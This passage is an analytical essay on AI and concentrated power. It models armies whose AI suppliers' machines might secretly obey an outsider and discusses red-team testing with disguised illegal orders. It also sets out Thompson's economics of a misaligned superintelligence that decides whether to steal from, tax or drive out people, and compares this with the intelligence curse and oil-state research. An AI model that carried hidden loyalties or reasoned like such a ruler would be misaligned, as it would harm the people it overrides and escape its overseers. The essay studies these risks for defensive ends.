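Buying from several suppliers may help keep both firms and rulers in check, but it makes a coup less likely only if the loyal machines would fight the disloyal ones. Suppose that each firm's machines have a 10 per cent chance of secretly obeying an outsider. If one firm supplies the whole army, the chance that the outsider controls it is 10 per cent. If three firms each supply a third, and a coup needs two-thirds of the army, the chance falls to 2.8 per cent, even assuming that any two disloyal groups would join forces. But if a third of the army is enough for a coup, the chance rises to 27 per cent, because any one firm's machines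 could carry it out. These figures hold only if the firms' failures are independent, which they would not be if all three used the same flawed software.

Competition among suppliers protects an army against one firm's hidden loyalties, but it also lets a ruler replace a firm that openly refuses him. A supplier's refusal therefore restrains a ruler only if every other capable supplier refuses too. Anthropic could withhold its own model, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying one elsewhere.

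Developers could instead build machines that obey only lawful orders. Forethought recommends this but admits that it is hard to do. Current military AI follows instructions, and people judge whether those instructions are legal. A machine that made this judgment might lack enough information about the situation, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves may disagree about what the law requires. A leader could also use another AI system to write a convincing legal justification for a coup.

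Such a machine would in principle be compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", but someone has to decide what is lawful. The appeals court accepted that a model can be a security risk if it might not do what the department considers authorised. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials told the court that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if the department could apply the label over any safeguard it disliked. If they are right, firms that want military contracts will be reluctant to build in refusals of any kind.

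Robots running the same model would also obey or refuse together, whereas soldiers can decide separately. Suppose that a coup needs ten army units, and that each commander has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is less than 3 per cent. If the ten units are robots running one model, and that model has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 70 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so the difference would be smaller in practice. A model that reliably recognised illegal orders would be a better check than human soldiers, since a ruler could not frighten or bribe it. But if the model wrongly judged an order to defend the country to be illegal, every unit would stop at once.

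An army can test whether the machines would obey illegal orders before it deploys them. Forethought recommends that several independent groups try to make such systems break their rules. The testers would need to disguise the illegal orders and attach plausible legal opinions, as someone planning a real coup would.

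## Would a ruler who needs no human labour still protect people?

A ruler with machine guards no longer needs soldiers, but he still has a selfish reason to protect his subjects if he lives off what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks whether the same reason would restrain a ruler that was itself a machine. He imagines an artificial superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, that wants resources and gives no weight to human welfare. Many AI safety researchers think such a system would take whatever it wanted, with catastrophic results for humanity. Thompson responds with the theory of predatory government, including Olson's argument that a bandit who stays in one place does better by taxing people than by ruining them.

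Thompson's system has the goal of making paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from the people who own it. Thompson works through four cases, and people are in a weaker position in each one than in the one before. He uses letters for the payoffs, so the figures here are invented to fit his assumptions. In every case, the system gains 4 by buying zinc at the market price and 10 by stealing a full year's supply.

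### From punishment to payment in advance

To begin with, people can still punish the system, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The system loses 5 if it is punished for stealing, so it will buy the zinc if it expects punishment. Suppose people lose 8 from an unpunished theft. If they would lose only 3 by taking back the zinc and punishing the system, they will do so, and the system will not steal. If they would lose 12, they will put up with the theft, and the system will steal because it can foresee this. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much.

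In the next case, the system is too strong to punish, but equally strong systems control the land nearby. It no longer buys anything. If it steals everything, it gains 10 this year, but then some people move their production to a rival's territory, and it gains only 5 in each later year. It could instead skim off 7 every year, which leaves people enough to make them stay. Stealing therefore brings in 3 more now and 2 less in every later year. If S is the gain from stealing, T the gain from skimming, s the yearly gain after people have left, and δ the value today of one unit next year, the system skims when

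δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

With these figures, δ has to be at least 0.6. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft". This market works only if some rival would take less than the local thief, and Thompson assumes that one would. Konrad and Skaperdas's lords fought over peasants instead of competing to attract them, so people under such lords would not be able to choose a rival who takes less.

Thompson then considers a system with no rivals. It would still collect less later if it stole everything now, because people who have lost everything have little reason to mine more zinc. The same condition therefore applies, and a patient system collects a tax of 7 instead of stealing 10. This is Olson's encompassing interest. Thompson extends it to slavery, arguing that a patient owner would give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if this raised their output enough. He also thinks the system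 might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule if that led people to produce more.

Thompson expects the system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies. He therefore warns against trying to make AI safer by giving it short-term preferences, since a short-sighted system that became powerful anyway would have less reason to hold back. But a long life does not guarantee patience. A system that could double its resources every year would value a unit of zinc next year at only half a unit today, because it could invest half a unit now and have one next year. In this example, it would steal even if it expected to last forever. A system that grew by 25 per cent a year would value next year's unit at 0.8 and would tax instead of stealing.

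In the last case, the system has only one chance to take anything. This might happen if many systems had weak claims to the same zinc and none could count on coming back. If people mine a large surplus, the system will steal it, so they mine only enough for themselves. The system then gains 1 by robbing them, or 2 by ignoring them and working elsewhere. To get more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It will do so if a purchase worth 4 on delivery is worth at least 2 to it today. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

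The argument is clever, but it assumes the system cannot threaten people who produce too little. The lord who burned crops could have told his village to grow more or lose its houses. Thompson also says that people are worse off here than under a patient tax collector, which does not match his own payoffs. On those figures, people would prefer a ruler who could not come back, because they would be paid in advance and get the full gain from trade, whereas taxed people lose something every year.

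Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they cannot leave, and the system cares little about the future. He calls the usual story of "power + misalignment = doom" incomplete. Misalignment here means that the system's goals differ from those its makers intended.

### When people cost more than they bring in

Thompson's argument depends on people producing something useful to the system, unless they can punish it. Suppose a ruler spends 2 a year on each subject's upkeep, such as protection, roads and medicine, and takes half of what the subject produces. If she produces 10, he collects 5 and gains 3. If machines reduce the value of what she produces to 3, he collects 1.5 and loses 0.5, so he has no selfish reason to keep her.

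The ruler gains t·y − u from each subject, where t is the tax rate, y her output and u her upkeep. If her upkeep is 2 and the tax rate is one half, he breaks even when she produces 4. He could raise the rate, but at an output of 3 he would have to take more than two-thirds to make a profit, and she might then stop working. If she produces less than 2, no tax rate can cover her upkeep.

In Thompson's model, a ruler's patience protects a subject who is profitable to him, but it does not help an unprofitable subject and can make her position worse. Suppose the ruler could drive her out at a one-time cost of 3 and save 0.5 this year and every year after. If his discount factor δ is 0.5, those savings are worth 1 to him today, so he lets her stay. If δ is 0.9, they are worth 5, so he drives her out.

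Even a profitable subject may occupy land that the ruler could use more profitably. A farmer who brings him 3 a year is worth less to him than a solar farm on the same land that would bring him 4. Automation also weakens Thompson's point that nobody can steal zinc before people have mined it. The ore and the sunlight are there whether or not anyone works the land, and a strike by the miners would not stop a ruler whose machines could dig.

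The ruler might also leave unprofitable people alone. They would lose his protection but keep what they grew, as Thompson's subsistence miners do when the system ignores them. How well they lived would depend on whether he wanted their land and whether anyone else attacked them.

Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient system that wants nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that they would have more reason to do so if the harm were greater. But the bribe has to be something the system values. If it would lose 5 units of value by moving a factory and gain only 1 from everything people own, they cannot bribe it to move, however much the pollution hurts them.

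### The intelligence curse

The same calculation applies to human rulers who own the machines. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can affect who stays in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A government that builds schools gets back some of the money when the pupils grow up and pay tax. If AI did nearly all paid work better and more cheaply, the schools would no longer bring in this revenue.

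Drago and Laine compare such a government to a rentier state, one that lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. This income may harm a country's economy or government, an effect known as the "resource curse". Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army. *Position* (2026) draws the same parallel and urges governments to start taxing AI now, before they lose their reason to care about citizens.

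In response to *The Intelligence Curse*, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that if AI ran the whole economy, it would already be dangerously capable and probably out of human control. Elites might then never have to choose whether to share their wealth, and people would face Thompson's system instead. But machines could make most workers unprofitable well before they did every job, so elites might face that choice first.

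### What oil money does to governments

*Position* gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. Oman is a bad example. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares it with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above 8,000 dollars a year between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money.

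Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers faced. Oman faced organised revolutionary movements in the 1960s and 1970s, and its rulers used public services to win people away from them. An oil state can do this more easily than a poor one because it can pay for both soldiers and schools. In a comparison of many countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states that had faced such a threat than in those that had not, over the 15 years after it began. The evidence on primary schools was mixed. Separatist movements did not have this effect, probably because better schools do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

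The sultan needed to keep his subjects from joining a revolution, even though he did not need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that rulers with advanced AI would still have this motive, because surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. They also point out that a ruler who pays people to stay calm can go back to repression later.

Research on democracy gives the pessimists more support. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Other natural resources do not show the same consistent link. Oil also does not reliably destroy existing democracies. Some studies find that it makes them more stable, while others find no such benefit.

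Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between oil dependence and dictatorship in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that lasting differences between countries might explain both, so they followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil dependence made countries more authoritarian.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and agreed with them about the years before the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, or five times as often if "oil producer" means a country with at least 500 dollars of oil income per person instead of 100. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to governments receiving more of the profits.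 Foreign companies had kept most of them until governments seized oilfields or renegotiated contracts in the 1960s and 1970s. This explanation fits the intelligence curse fairly well, because it suggests the danger comes from money that reaches a government without passing through its people.

The timing could have another explanation, since many things changed around 1980. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of 29 studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, but that the link varied by region and by countries' institutions. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, go further and think that researchers have mistaken events particular to the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that Guyana's huge recent oil discovery has not transformed its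 politics in the way the theory predicts, though such effects might take decades to appear.

Comparing towns within one country avoids many of these problems. Luis Martinez did this in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, which studies Colombia, where municipalities pay for basic services out of local taxes, national transfers and royalties from oil and minerals. The study uses changes in tax and royalty income that are unrelated to how well a town is run. Tax revenue rises when officials update the register of property values, and royalties rise with the world price of oil. A later version found that extra tax revenue improved education, health and water services more than an equal increase in royalties, even though the rules earmarked royalties for those services. This is better evidence than a comparison of Norway with Equatorial Guinea that the source of a government's money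 matters. But the Colombian towns still had voters and a national government above them, so they cannot show what a ruler with neither would do.

### Would people still have something to sell?

Economists usually answer the fear that machines will make people useless by pointing to comparative advantage. Even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade by doing what she is least bad at. Thompson relies on this idea. The system he describes could mine zinc better than people can, but its time may be worth more in engineering.

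Suppose that in an hour a machine can either mine 10 units of zinc or do engineering worth 100, while a person can mine 1 unit of zinc. An hour of human mining saves the machine a tenth of an hour, which it can spend on engineering worth 10. The person's hour is therefore worth 10, even though the machine mines ten times as fast.

However, people also use food, land and energy. If the resources that keep one person working for an hour could run a machine for a twentieth of an hour, the machine would produce engineering worth 5, and employing her is profitable. If they could run it for a fifth of an hour, it would produce 20, and the ruler gains by using them for the machine instead. Comparative advantage means that she can do something useful, but her work may still be worth less than what the machine could produce with the same resources. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage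 in some task after tractors arrived, but farmers stopped keeping most of them.

The reply therefore holds only if machine time stays scarce and human upkeep stays cheap relative to what people produce. Drago and Laine cite Matthew Barnett, who doubts that this will last. If owners can keep adding AI workers, labour becomes plentiful and most income goes to whoever owns the capital and land that all workers need. Wages could then fall below what a person needs to survive, while machines kept working for less. Barnett guessed a one in three chance of this happening before 2045 and a two in three chance before 2125, though he thought AI might complement human work for some time.

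### Owning the machines

People who could not earn a living might still live on income from machines they owned. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that the same AI system has a different value depending on who owns it and who has bargaining power over it. Norway's oil fund, an example of wide ownership, holds more than 300,000 dollars for every citizen. The best outcome that Drago and Laine expect by default is a richer but more unequal version of Norway.

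Under this reply, people would have an income, but the ruler could still take their machines by force. A ruler has reason not to rob a miner of everything, because she would then mine less next year. But a machine that produces 10 a year still produces 10 after he confiscates it, whereas taxing its owner would bring him only 5. In Thompson's formula, S and s are both 10 and T is 5, so the condition for restraint becomes 0 ≥ 5, which is false however patient the ruler is. Ownership would restrain him only if the owners did something useful that he could not replace, could move the machines out of reach, or had courts and voters strong enough to stop him.

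Norway had such courts and voters before it found oil. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service, which is why some Norwegian economists doubt that other countries can copy it. The order matters for AI too, because citizens would have to secure their shares while the government still needed their labour.

The size of the shares may also matter. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, found that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent conflict, but sharing a small part can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevented conflict more effectively than payments to local governments. If the same is true of AI wealth, paying people a token dividend could make conflict more likely than paying them nothing.

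### Rulers who want people around

A ruler might also protect people because he cares about them, wants their admiration, or believes he has a duty to them. Drago and Laine accept that moral and political ideas since the Enlightenment have led states to treat people better, and that greater wealth has made this affordable. In the upkeep example, the ruler will keep a subject who produces 3 if he values her presence at 0.5 a year. If machines earn him 1,000 for each subject, this amount is only 0.05 per cent of his income. A very rich ruler would therefore need only a little goodwill to keep everyone alive, and not much more to make them comfortable.

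But the cost of goodwill may rise with his wealth. The land and energy that support one person might earn him 100 if he used them for machines instead, so keeping her would cost him a tenth of his income. A rival who cared less about people could spend that tenth on weapons. This reply therefore holds only if there is enough land and energy for both people and machines, or if the ruler is secure enough to ignore his rivals.

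It also requires the goodwill to last. An elected leader may value his citizens partly because they vote, but that reason disappears if obedient machines let him cancel the election. A king's heir may not share his love for his people. Thompson rules out goodwill by assuming a system with no concern for human welfare, so for an AI ruler this reply depends on whether its developers can build in some concern and preserve it when the system designs its successors.
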